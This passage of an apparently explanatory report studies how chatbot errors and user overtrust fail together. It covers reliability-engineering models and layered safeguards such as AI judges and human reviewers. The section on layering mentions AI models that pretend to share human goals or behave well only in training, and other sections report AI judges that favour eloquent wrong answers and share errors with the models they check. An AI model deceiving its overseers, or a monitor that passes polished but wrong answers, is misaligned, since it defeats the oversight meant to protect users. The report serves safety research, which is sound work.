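7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For joint failure rates of 2.5 and 10.5 percent, this gives 145 people per version, or 290 in total. Random assignment helps so much because the researchers compare the full effect of the style, instead of searching for the small correlation it leaves in a mixture.

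A higher joint rate would show that the ingratiating version does more harm, but not that it raises both failures. If users accepted half of the errors in either style, an increase in the error rate from 5 to 21 percent would produce the same two joint rates. Researchers have to test each effect separately:

| Comparison | Plain | Ingratiating | Needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | 2.5% | 10.5% | 145 people |
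| Error rate | 5% | 15% | about 140 answers, no users |
| Acceptance, if everyone sees a wrong answer | 50% | 70% | about 90 people |
| Acceptance, if errors arise naturally | 50% | 70% | about 1,260 people |

The last number is so large because most people would see a correct answer. With 145 people per version, only about 7 would get a wrong plain answer and 22 a wrong ingratiating one. Measuring acceptance takes far fewer people in the second experiment, where every answer is wrong. The two experiments together need about 470 people.

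These numbers depend heavily on the effect sizes, which are invented here. Halving a difference roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Yazan and colleagues estimated that warmth would raise a 50 percent chance of accepting a wrong answer to 67 percent, which takes about 130 people per version to detect. But their interval goes down to 52 percent, and detecting an effect that small would take about 9,800 people per version.

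Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion. If one person's outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, asking six questions per person doubles the number of observations required. Comparing the joint rates then takes 290 answers per version, from about 49 people. Recruiting more people can't make up for having few questions, because a result from six questions may depend on those particular six.

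### How such a study can go wrong

Most of the likely problems leave signs in the data, if the researchers collect what they need to see them:

| Problem | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| The versions differ too little in style | People rate both as about equally warm or flattering |
| Retraining damaged the model | A version retrained in the original tone makes just as many errors |
| Graders are more lenient towards one style | Their verdicts change when someone rewrites the same answers in the other style |
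| More people drop out of one group | Completion rates differ, or the remaining groups differ in trust measured beforehand |
| Participants ask the two versions different questions | Average difficulty differs between the groups |
| The difficulty score includes the effect of the trait | The effect shrinks with scores from similar chatbots and returns with scores from people |
| Users accept almost everything | Acceptance is near 100 percent for both versions, leaving no room for an increase |
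| A few people or questions produce the result | The estimate changes sharply when the researchers leave them out |
| Users learn from the errors they notice | The gap in acceptance is widest on the first question and narrows later |

Letting participants write their own questions would make the study more realistic, but it would weaken the comparison. People may tell an ingratiating chatbot more about their feelings and beliefs, which can cause further errors. Those errors are an effect of the style, so the researchers should count them when they estimate total harm. They would need fixed questions to find out how much of the harm comes from the answers themselves.

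Learning during the study can also be informative. An experiment with one question per person measures the effect of style before trust can respond to errors. Over several weeks, people using the version that makes more errors might become warier of it, at least if they discover its mistakes. A longer study with feedback could therefore find a smaller effect on acceptance than a short one. Both results could be right, because the short study's result applies to new users and the longer study's to experienced users who find out when they have been misled.

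## Estimating the joint failure rate with common-cause models

Until researchers run such experiments, anyone who needs a joint failure rate has to estimate it from error rates and acceptance rates that were measured separately. Reliability engineers have the same problem with pumps, valves and control-room staff, and have several formulas for it. The formulas differ in the data they need and in their assumptions about how a shared cause works.

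Most of the examples below use the invented chatbot that answers plainly in half of its conversations and in an ingratiating style in the other half. It gets 10 percent of its answers wrong, and users would accept 60 percent of its answers if they were wrong. Multiplying these two rates gives a joint failure rate of 6 percent, but the true rate is 6.5 percent.

### Limits that hold whatever the cause

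If p is the error rate and q is the rate at which users would accept wrong answers, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ joint rate ≤ min(p, q)

A joint failure requires both a model error and user overtrust, so it can't be more common than the rarer of the two. Its rate has a lower limit above zero only when the two rates add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose a model gets 30 percent of its answers wrong and users would accept 90 percent of all its answers. Even if the 10 percent they rejected were all wrong, they would still accept a wrong answer in 20 percent of conversations.

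For the invented chatbot, the joint failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. Although that range is wide, limits like these are sometimes enough. If a hospital can tolerate joint failures in 1 percent of answers and its chatbot is wrong in only 0.8 percent, the hospital doesn't need to know how the failures are related.

Knowing the rates for separate groups of users can narrow the range. In the earlier example of false beliefs, the chatbot was wrong 10 percent of the time and the average acceptance rate was 50 percent, so the limits on the joint rate are again 0 and 10 percent. For the fifth of users who held a false belief, the error and acceptance rates were 30 and 90 percent, which gives limits of 20 and 30 percent. For everyone else they were 5 and 40 percent, which gives limits of 0 and 5 percent. Averaged over all users, the joint rate must lie between 4 and 10 percent,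 and in the example it was 7 percent.

An analyst can also describe where the joint rate falls between independence and the upper limit. Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari (2026), in *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution*, do this for encryption systems that combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. They write

joint rate = (1 − ρ)pq + ρ × min(p, q)

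where ρ is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the rarer failure always comes with the other. This is Cole's coefficient under another name. For the invented chatbot it is 0.125, and 0.875 × 6 percent plus 0.125 × 10 percent gives 6.5 percent. The number measures how strongly the failures are linked, but it is no help in finding out why.

### The beta factor

The simplest model with an explicit shared cause uses the *beta factor* (β), the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also disables its partners. For two similar components that each fail at rate Q,

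joint rate = ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

The first term covers independent failures that coincide, and the second covers failures from the shared cause. If each component fails 10 percent of the time and β is 10 percent, the joint rate is 0.81 + 1.00 = 1.81 percent, compared with 1 percent under independence. If each fails only 1 percent of the time, the joint rate is 0.108 percent, almost 11 times the 0.01 percent expected under independence.

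To estimate β, engineers need failure records and a judgement about which failures shared a cause. The components should also be alike. According to the NRC, the groups to which its analysts apply common-cause models are usually similar in things like mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Two reviewers with the same training would fit this description, and so would two copies of one model checking each other's answers.

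The beta-factor model fits a chatbot and its user badly because they fail at different rates. If a shared cause accounted for joint failures in 1.4 percent of conversations, those would be 14 percent of the hypothetical chatbot's errors but only about 2 percent of the cases in which users would accept a wrong answer, so no single β describes both.

The usual formula also breaks down when failures are common. If two components each fail 60 percent of the time and β is 10 percent, it gives a joint rate of 35.2 percent, which is less than the 36 percent expected under independence. With that β, the formula falls below independence once Q passes about 53 percent, because it subtracts the shared failures from Q as though a component could never have both a shared and an independent cause of failure at once. This hardly matters for pumps, which rarely fail, but it matters for overtrust, because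 many of the experiments in earlier sections found that people accepted more than half of wrong answers.

### Three or more components

The beta factor assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. US nuclear analysts mostly use two extensions that drop this assumption.

The *multiple-Greek-letter model* adds a parameter for each extra component. With three components, β is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables at least one partner, and γ is the share of those failures whose cause disables both partners. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors, with β at 10 percent and γ at 50 percent, then a single shared cause makes all three miss an error 0.5 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5). Misses that have separate causes but happen to coincide raise the total to about 0.64 percent. The beta-factor model would give 1.07 percent, and assuming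 independence would give 0.1 percent.

The *alpha-factor model* starts from failure events, which are often easier to count. Suppose a log contains 100 events, of which 90 affected one reviewer, 7 affected two and 3 affected all three. The alpha factors are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. An analyst can convert them into β and γ by counting individual misses. The events produced 90 + 14 + 9 = 113 misses, of which 23 were shared, so β is about 20 percent. Nine of those 23 came from events that affected all three reviewers, so γ is about 39 percent.

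Such counts are misleading when failures are common, unless someone establishes the cause of each one. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors independently, about 10 percent of the errors missed by at least one of them will be missed by exactly two, purely by chance. An analyst who treated every shared miss as a common-cause event would find a link where there was none. Investigators can usually establish whether one fire burned two cables, but it is much harder to establish why two people overlooked the same sentence.

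Engineers have also included the causes of failure explicitly in the model's parameters to try to make the estimate more accurate, an approach described in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026). Including causes is the right approach for chatbots too, because a developer who wants to reduce joint failures needs to know whether to change the tone, the training or the questions the chatbot will answer.

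### The common-shock model

The *common-shock model* allows the two failure rates to differ. It assumes that some shared event, the shock, makes both failures certain, and that otherwise they happen independently. Let c be the probability of the shock, and let m and u be the probabilities that the model errs and that the user would accept a wrong answer when there is no shock. Then

p = c + (1 − c)m

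q = c + (1 − c)u

joint rate = c + (1 − c)mu

Solving these equations for c gives

c = (joint rate − pq) / (1 − p − q + joint rate)

The numerator is the covariance, and the denominator is the share of conversations with neither failure. For the invented chatbot, c is 0.005 / 0.365, or about 1.4 percent. Under this model, the shock causes about 14 percent of the chatbot's errors.

The calculation requires the joint rate as an input, but that is the quantity the analyst wanted to estimate. The model is therefore most useful for predicting the effect of a change. If a training course halved u, from 59 to 30 percent, the joint rate would fall from 6.5 to 3.9 percent. Greater user care could never reduce it below 1.4 percent, because care does not prevent failures caused by the shock. Alotaibi and colleagues prove a related result that if the shared cause is at least as common as the first safeguard's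 separate failures, adding a second safeguard can at most halve the failure rate.

The model's weakness is its assumption that the shock makes failure certain. An ingratiating style does nothing so drastic. The invented chatbot is still right in 85 percent of its ingratiating answers, and users still reject 30 percent of the wrong ones. Treating the style as a shock leads to bad predictions about what would happen without it:

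| Share of ingratiating conversations | Joint rate now | Fitted shock (c) | Predicted joint rate without the shock | True joint rate if all answers were plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 1.4% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| 75% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 7.4% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 10.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 2.5% |

When every conversation is ingratiating, changing the style would prevent three quarters of the joint failures. But because the style never varies, the covariance is zero, and so is the fitted shock. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the chatbot and its users had no shared cause of failure and that changing the style would achieve nothing.

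The common-shock model suits cases where one event makes both failures nearly certain. Suppose a clinic publishes a leaflet with the wrong dose of a medicine. A chatbot finds the leaflet online and repeats the dose, and a patient checks the answer against a printed copy and sees that they match. Alotaibi and colleagues use the model for such causes, including an attack on a computer that runs both encryption methods.

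### The mixture model

A *mixture model* divides conversations into types and adds up the joint failures from each:

joint rate = sum over types of (share × error rate × acceptance rate)

This model produced the 6.5 percent figure for the invented chatbot in the earlier tables. Its acceptance rate has to be the rate at which users accept wrong answers of that type. The model suits sycophancy, warmth and fluency better than the other models do because it lets a trait make both failures more likely without making either certain. It also works when every conversation has the trait, and it can predict the effect of removing the trait.

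In return, the analyst needs an error rate and an acceptance rate for every type. For warmth, published research supplies some of the inputs:

| Input | Main value | Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm share of conversations | 50% | 0 to 100% | Assumed |
| Error rate of neutral answers | 15% | 4 to 35% | Assumed; the range covers the original models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested |
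| Extra errors when warm | 7.4 points | 0 to 8.6 points | Borrowed from Ibrahim and colleagues; the lower end is zero because neutral training did as much damage in the small models that Shi and colleagues tested |
| Acceptance of wrong neutral answers | 50% | 30 to 80% | Assumed |
| Acceptance of wrong warm answers | 67% | 52 to 80% | Calculated from the odds ratio that Yazan and colleagues found, starting from 50% |

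The main values reproduce the earlier example, in which the joint rate was 7.5 percent for neutral answers and 11.3 percent overall. Setting both effects of warmth to the low ends of their ranges gives 7.8 percent for warm answers and 7.7 percent overall. Setting both to the high ends gives 18.9 percent for warm answers and 13.2 percent overall. Warmth might therefore make almost no difference, or it might multiply joint failures by two and a half.

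The assumed inputs matter at least as much. If neutral answers are wrong only 4 percent of the time and warmth still adds 7.4 points, making the chatbot warm raises the joint rate from 2.0 to 7.6 percent, almost a fourfold increase. If neutral answers are wrong 35 percent of the time, the joint rate rises from 17.5 to 28.4 percent, which is much more harm but an increase of only about 60 percent. Warmth also probably wouldn't raise a very accurate model's error rate by as many points as a poor one's. To improve the estimate, a developer should first measure the chatbot's error rate in each tone, which requires no users.

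Changing the starting acceptance rate has a smaller effect on the comparison. If users accept 30 percent of wrong neutral answers, the same odds ratio implies that they accept 47 percent of wrong warm ones, and warmth raises the joint rate from 4.5 to 10.6 percent. If they accept 80 percent of wrong neutral answers, warmth raises the joint rate from 12.0 to 20.0 percent.

Across all of these cases, multiplying the average rates for a half-warm chatbot comes within about one percentage point of the mixture.

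But tone may not be the only link between the two failures. A mixture assumes that errors and acceptance are independent *within* each type, so it misses any cause that the analyst has not separated out. Take the earlier example in which a fifth of users hold a false belief, and suppose half of all conversations are warm. The neutral rates are the invented ones from that example. The extra errors due to warmth are those that Ibrahim and colleagues found, 7.4 points without a false belief and 11 with one. Warmth raises the odds of acceptance by the factor of 2.1 from Yazan and colleagues:

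| Conversation | Share | Wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no false belief | 40% | 5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Neutral, false belief | 10% | 30% | 90% | 27.0% |
| Warm, no false belief | 40% | 12.4% | 58% | 7.2% |
| Warm, false belief | 10% | 41% | 95% | 38.9% |

The joint rate over all conversations is 10.3 percent. Analysts who separated fewer types would get lower estimates:

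| What the analyst separates | Estimated joint rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (multiplying the averages) | 8.1% |
| Tone only | 8.4% |
| False beliefs only | 10.0% |
| Both | 10.3% |

Splitting the conversations by tone barely improves on multiplying the two overall failure rates, while splitting them by belief removes most of the error. This result depends on the invented rates, but the reason for it is general. Failure rates differ far more between users with and without false beliefs than between warm and neutral answers. An analyst with a limited budget should first separate the conversations that differ most in both failure rates, even if the difference has nothing to do with the chatbot's personality.

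Each further distinction leaves less data for each type. Two tones, two states of belief and two levels of difficulty make eight types, each with its own share, error rate and acceptance rate. A study with 200 wrong answers would average 25 per type, with far fewer for the rare ones.

### Dependence levels for human checkers

Analysts often have no data on how a checker performs when the work in front of them is wrong. The nuclear industry's best-known solution was to have experts judge the dependence and then look up a formula. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out five levels as part of a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. If k is the probability that a person fails at a task when it is unrelated to the one before, the formulas give the probability that they fail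 when the previous task has gone wrong:

| Level of dependence | Formula | Checker who misses 10% when independent | User who accepts 60% when independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 60% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 62% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 65.7% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 80% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

If a model gets 10 percent of its answers wrong, the checker in the third column misses errors in 1 percent of all answers at zero dependence, 2.3 percent at moderate dependence and 5.5 percent at high dependence. The differences are much smaller for the user in the last column, who would accept most errors even at zero dependence.

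Swain and Guttmann treat tasks as more dependent if they are close together in time and place, or if the people who do them have similar status and training. They advise an analyst who can't decide between two levels of dependence to use the higher one.

Their example of a tax return shows how the dependence between a person's work and their own check of it can vary. Someone who adds up a column of figures again in the same direction is likely to repeat a slip, so dependence is high. Adding in the opposite direction makes it low, though not zero, because a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. If the person waits a day, the second addition is essentially independent of the first. But if they misread an ambiguous instruction the first time, they will probably misread it again, and dependence remains high or complete.

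The example also includes a case much like that of a user with a false belief. A customer gives a tax firm an incorrect but believable record of expenses. The firm can't check the record, so its calculations depend completely on the customer's mistake.

All five formulas give a failure probability of a + (1 − a)k, where a, the level of dependence, is 5 percent at the low level, about 14 percent at moderate and 50 percent at high. When the model's errors are rarer than users' acceptance, a equals Alotaibi and colleagues' ρ. For the invented chatbot, a is 12.5 percent, just below the moderate level.

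Little evidence supports the percentages. Swain and Guttmann first tried roughly 25, 50 and 75 percent, but rejected them because even low dependence then produced far more joint failures than zero dependence. They chose the current values as interim ones because they gave more believable results. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the values never had a documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

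Yang and Park show how to estimate the level from data instead:

a = (both − first × k) / (first × (1 − k))

"First" is the number of trials in which the first task failed, and "both" is the number in which both did. The invented chatbot gave 200 wrong answers in 2,000 conversations, and users accepted 130 of them. If k is 60 percent, a is (130 − 120) / 80, or 12.5 percent. An analyst needs a separate source for k, such as an experiment in which people see a representative set of wrong answers.

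Even that many conversations would not be enough to determine which level of dependence applies. For 130 acceptances out of 200, the 95 percent Wilson interval is 58 to 71 percent. If k is known exactly, dependence could be anywhere from zero to 28 percent, and the upper end is twice the value for the moderate level.

Yang and Park applied their formula to data from students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20 to 100 percent, which seems to imply much more dependence than the low and moderate levels allow. But each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and six of the eight estimates rest on a single student who failed at both actions. Every pair listed had at least one joint failure, so pairs with no dependence may have been left out. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary, and it is better evidence that the method is workable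 than that the estimates are accurate.

Swain and Guttmann tell analysts to use data on dependence wherever they exist, and to estimate the probabilities directly if they have more confidence in doing so. In one of their examples, a technician sets up test equipment wrongly and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. Half of these mistakes make the instruments look slightly off, and half make them look badly off. The technician misses 10 percent of the mistakes with small effects, but only 0.1 percent of those with large effects. Overall, the technician misses about 5 percent of the mistakes, and nearly all of those have small effects.

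This is a mixture model with two types of error, and the distinction would be useful for chatbots too. If a new version of a chatbot makes fewer absurd errors and the same number of plausible ones, its error rate will fall but the share of its errors that users accept will rise. A model with a single dependence level for all errors would not show that rise.

A newer NRC method also moves away from fixed levels. Analysts identify how the first failure changes the context of the next task, then recalculate the probability of failure in that context. This would suit cases where the chatbot's error itself misleads the user, such as when the wrong medicine name sends someone to the wrong leaflet.

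The original THERP levels are still reasonable for a rough first estimate when a human reviewer checks a model's answers and nobody has tested the reviewer on wrong ones. They are less useful for ordinary users, because going from zero to high dependence in the example raises acceptance only from 60 to 80 percent, and the starting rate may be uncertain by more than those 20 points.

### Should anyone borrow numbers from hardware?

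The formulas can be useful for chatbots even if the values engineers use in them are not. A beta factor for pumps reflects how often pumps share power supplies, maintenance crews and manufacturing faults, so there is no reason to expect the same percentage for a language model and its reader. Pump designs also change slowly, whereas a company can change a chatbot's tone for every user overnight.

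The THERP levels do at least describe people, but those people are trained operators following written procedures. Swain and Guttmann also considered only positive dependence, because they thought nuclear plants were cooperative places where one person's failure would rarely make another more careful. Chatbots can make users wary, as Carro's openly flattering one did for some participants. If errors came mostly in answers that made users wary, users could accept wrong answers less often than they would if errors and trust were independent, and none of the five levels allows for this.

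The argument for borrowing a dependence value is that leaving dependence out means assuming it is zero, which is usually the worst guess available. Swain and Guttmann make this argument for human errors in general, and recommend assuming low dependence rather than zero when analysts haven't studied the tasks in detail. The argument is good when failures are rare and there are no data. But the NRC warns that uncertainty about how to group components can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failures, so a borrowed value is not necessarily cautious.

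Analysts seldom need to borrow an estimate for a chatbot and its users, because users often accept so many of the chatbot's errors that a cautious analyst can assume they accept all of them.

Borrowing β from pump data can distort the estimate much more when two expert reviewers each miss 1 percent of errors. The share of errors they both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 1 percent, and independence predicts 0.01 percent. A β of 1 percent raises the estimate to 0.02 percent, and a β of 10 percent raises it to 0.11 percent. At 10 percent, the estimate is little more than β multiplied by the miss rate, so it depends heavily on whether pumps and reviewers share failures at similar rates. Giving both reviewers the same set of wrong answers and counting the ones they both miss would allow β to be estimated for those reviewers.

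## Testing whether layered safeguards fail independently

A company can put a series of safeguards, or *layers*, between a model's mistake and the person it might harm. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells customers whether they can safely take two medicines together. The first layer is the model's training, which makes wrong answers rarer. A second model then checks each answer, a pharmacist reviews it, and the customer decides whether to believe it. A wrong answer does harm only if it gets past all four layers.

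Suppose the model gets 10 percent of its answers wrong, the checking model and the pharmacist each miss 20 percent of wrong answers, and customers accept 60 percent of wrong answers. If these hypothetical failures were independent, 0.24 percent of answers would do harm. But the pharmacist sees only the errors that the checking model missed, and customers see only those that both missed. If the pharmacist misses half of the errors that arrive and customers accept 90 percent of the errors that reach them, 0.9 percent of answers do harm, almost four times the prediction.

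A fluent explanation could weaken every layer. Raters may reward it during training, the checking model may score it highly, and the pharmacist and the customer may find it convincing. A popular misconception could get past all four, because both models learned from text that contains it and both people may believe it. An answer that agrees with a customer's false belief is less likely to fool everyone. The customer will probably accept it, but the pharmacist has no attachment to the belief. Ghanem points out that independence is a property of a pair of safeguards, not of either one alone. Two layers can also be independent for one kind of error and not for another.

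### Do AI judges favour polished answers?

Developers often use language models as "judges" to grade or check other models' answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether formatting affects their verdicts by giving five judges the same content in plain prose and with formatting. On 30 pairs, four of the five chose the formatted version 73 to 97 percent of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57 percent of the time on average. The sample is small, but these four judges favored formatting much more than the people did, so their preference probably reflects more than readability.

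Stronger models seem harder to sway. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias towards answers with meaningless padding fell from 0.55 for a very small model to about 0.13 for the most capable ones. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tested judges for 12 biases, including biases towards length, appeals to authority, assertive wording and sycophancy, found severe biases in most of them. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model in early 2025, was highly susceptible to several.

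A preference for polished answers is most dangerous when they are wrong. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites Wu and Aji's finding that AI judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified their choices by praising the style. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses test questions that pair a plain correct answer with an assertive wrong one, such as the claim that it is "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death.

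AI judges can also accept too much. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested them on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by school students. They recognised more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. A company that tested such a checker mostly on good answers would think it excellent, although it would let through more than three quarters of the bad ones.

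This is good evidence that style influences AI judges, and earlier sections described similar effects on people. But it doesn't show that the same wrong answers fool both. To test that, researchers would have to give AI judges and people the same polished wrong answers and count how many both fail to catch.

### The case for layering, and how it can fail

Dung and Mai argue that no single technique for making AI safe is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe, so developers need several. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time are far safer together than one that fails 1 percent of the time if their failures are independent, but ten times as likely to fail if they all fail at the same time. A developer may therefore gain more from a mediocre technique that fails in unusual circumstances than from a good one that fails when the others do.

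They examined seven techniques for seven *failure modes*, which are conditions that give a technique a real chance of failing. The techniques fall into three groups:

| Techniques | Cost | Overlap in failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback; the same method with feedback from an AI; training a strong model under a weaker supervisor | Low | Share almost all of them |
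| Debate, in which two AIs argue before a judge; representation engineering, which adjusts concepts inside a model | Moderate | Mostly complementary |
| Iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs; "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals | High | Fewest failure modes |

All three low-cost techniques could fail if models became much more capable very suddenly, pretended to share human goals, or behaved well in training but not elsewhere. Debate might expose a model that was pretending, while representation engineering might not. But both could fail if good behaviour learned in training didn't carry over to new situations.

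Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measurement. It concerns catastrophes rather than bad advice about medicines, but one of their failure modes applies directly to the pharmacy. The low-cost techniques and debate all assume that judging an answer is much easier than producing one. If that is false for a difficult medical question, the raters, the checking model, the pharmacist and the customer may all struggle to judge the same answers.

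### How many layers is a chain worth?

A tester can express the overlap between layers as an *effective number of independent layers*:

effective number = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

The joint miss rate is the share of wrong answers that every layer misses. The geometric mean is a kind of average. For two layers, it is the square root of the product of their miss rates.

Suppose two layers each miss 10 percent of wrong answers. If they fail independently, 1 percent of wrong answers get past both, and the effective number of layers is ln(0.01) / ln(0.10) = 2. If they miss exactly the same errors, it is 1. If 4 percent get past both, it is ln(0.04) / ln(0.10), or about 1.4, so the second layer adds less than half of what an independent one would add on this scale. Unlike the beta factor, this number rises as the layers become more independent.

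The lowest possible effective number is above 1 when the layers differ in quality. If one layer misses 5 percent of errors and the other misses 20 percent, including all those the first misses, the effective number is 1.3 even though the second layer adds nothing. Testers should therefore report this minimum too. Yang (2026), who introduced the measure in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that AI judges tended to miss the same cases as each other, while a rule-based check and a judge did not.

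### Mistakes that AI models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. A checking model will miss an error that it shares with the model it checks. If the first model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a checker that would answer Melbourne will still reject that answer, but one that would also answer Sydney will accept it.

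Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, this overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested nine AI judges on written answers from 39 models. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjustment for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model correct 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent. But on a multiple-choice version with an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

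Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Newer models can still fail together less often, because they also make fewer mistakes. For example, two models that each err independently on 20 percent of questions are both wrong on 4 percent, while two that each err on 3 percent and share every mistake are both wrong on only 3 percent.

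Choosing a checker from another company may help less than expected. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models from five families on the same true and false claims. It took the models' verdicts from their written output and, using simple classifiers called probes, from their internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent within them. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

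The benefit is small because correlation accounts for only some of the joint errors. Averaged over all pairs with the first type of probe, 9.1 percent of false claims were accepted by both models, compared with the 5.4 percent expected if their errors were independent. Eliminating the correlation would still leave more than half of the joint errors, so a company may do better with a more accurate checker than with one that is merely different.

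Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without an answer key, that two models share some errors. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. Across three sets of claims, 8 to 37 percent of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted in writing were false. The method could prove only 2 to 11 percent of the accepted statements false. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

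Adding more judges has the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, while the best single model was right on 71.8 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

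Kohli estimates that the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, calculated as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), where 0.39 is the average correlation between two judges' errors. This estimate applies to majority votes. For a chain in which a single objection stops an answer, the published error rates imply that the nine judges would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent layers. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the 100 people often disagreed as well. But the panel had a similar number of independent votes on three other sets of items, including one where the judges chose the better of two answers.

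### Do people catch what models miss?

People's errors seem to be less correlated with AI models' errors than the models' errors are with one another. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people and four models to distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones. The images were of the kind people submit as evidence in consumer disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods. The correlation in success on the same images was 0.66 to 0.84 between two models and 0.26 to 0.34 between a model and people.

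People were right and most of the models were wrong on 18.8 percent of the images, the reverse was true on 10.4 percent, and both groups were wrong on 15.2 percent. A human reviewer would therefore catch many of the models' mistakes but miss a large share of them.

The measured correlation between people and models is probably too low. Images had an average of fewer than three human verdicts each, so luck strongly affected whether people got an image right. That randomness weakens the correlation even if people and models find the same images hard.

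Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference with a larger and more varied set of tasks in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception by AI systems and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and a model, and at 0.60 between two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

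Unaided people, scored by the most common answer among three of them, were right on 62.5 percent of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 13 percent of items, but the published figures imply that both were wrong on 22 percent. People were still right on more than a third of the items Sonnet got wrong, so they were a useful safeguard, but a weaker one than if the errors had been independent.

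### When the reviewer sees the AI's answer first

Those people worked without AI. Shi, Christ and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance. In one, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The last two columns follow from the published figures:

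| How people worked | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong | Right when the AI was right | Person and AI both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% | 22% |
| With Sonnet's suggested answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% | 28% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% | 23% |
| With Gemini's smaller tasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% | 29% |

With Gemini's help, people were right slightly more often overall but corrected far fewer of its errors. The person and the model together went from being equivalent to about 1.5 independent layers to about 1.2. A company that measured only the reviewers' accuracy would conclude that the help had worked, even though it had made them a worse safeguard.

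The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups of raters may have contributed to the result. The AI answer used in the comparison also wasn't always the advice people had seen. But a randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cite supports the same conclusion. Qazi and colleagues (2026) found that physicians were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate when a language model gave them wrong recommendations, despite 20 hours of training in how to use AI.

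A reviewer who reads the AI's answer first may start by looking for reasons it could be right and never think of the alternative. Or the explanation may persuade the reviewer just as it would persuade a user. The experiment with Sonnet's suggestions somewhat supports the second possibility. People saw the suggestions in random order and didn't know which one Sonnet preferred, so they couldn't have been deferring to its ranking. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11 percent of the time on one set of items and 16 percent on another. Either Sonnet's wrong answers also convinced people, or the items were hard for both.

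Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. A reviewer can avoid this by making a judgement first, but an ordinary user usually can't, because people ask chatbots questions they can't answer themselves. The user, who is the last layer, is therefore the most exposed to whatever makes the answer persuasive.

### Testing the whole chain

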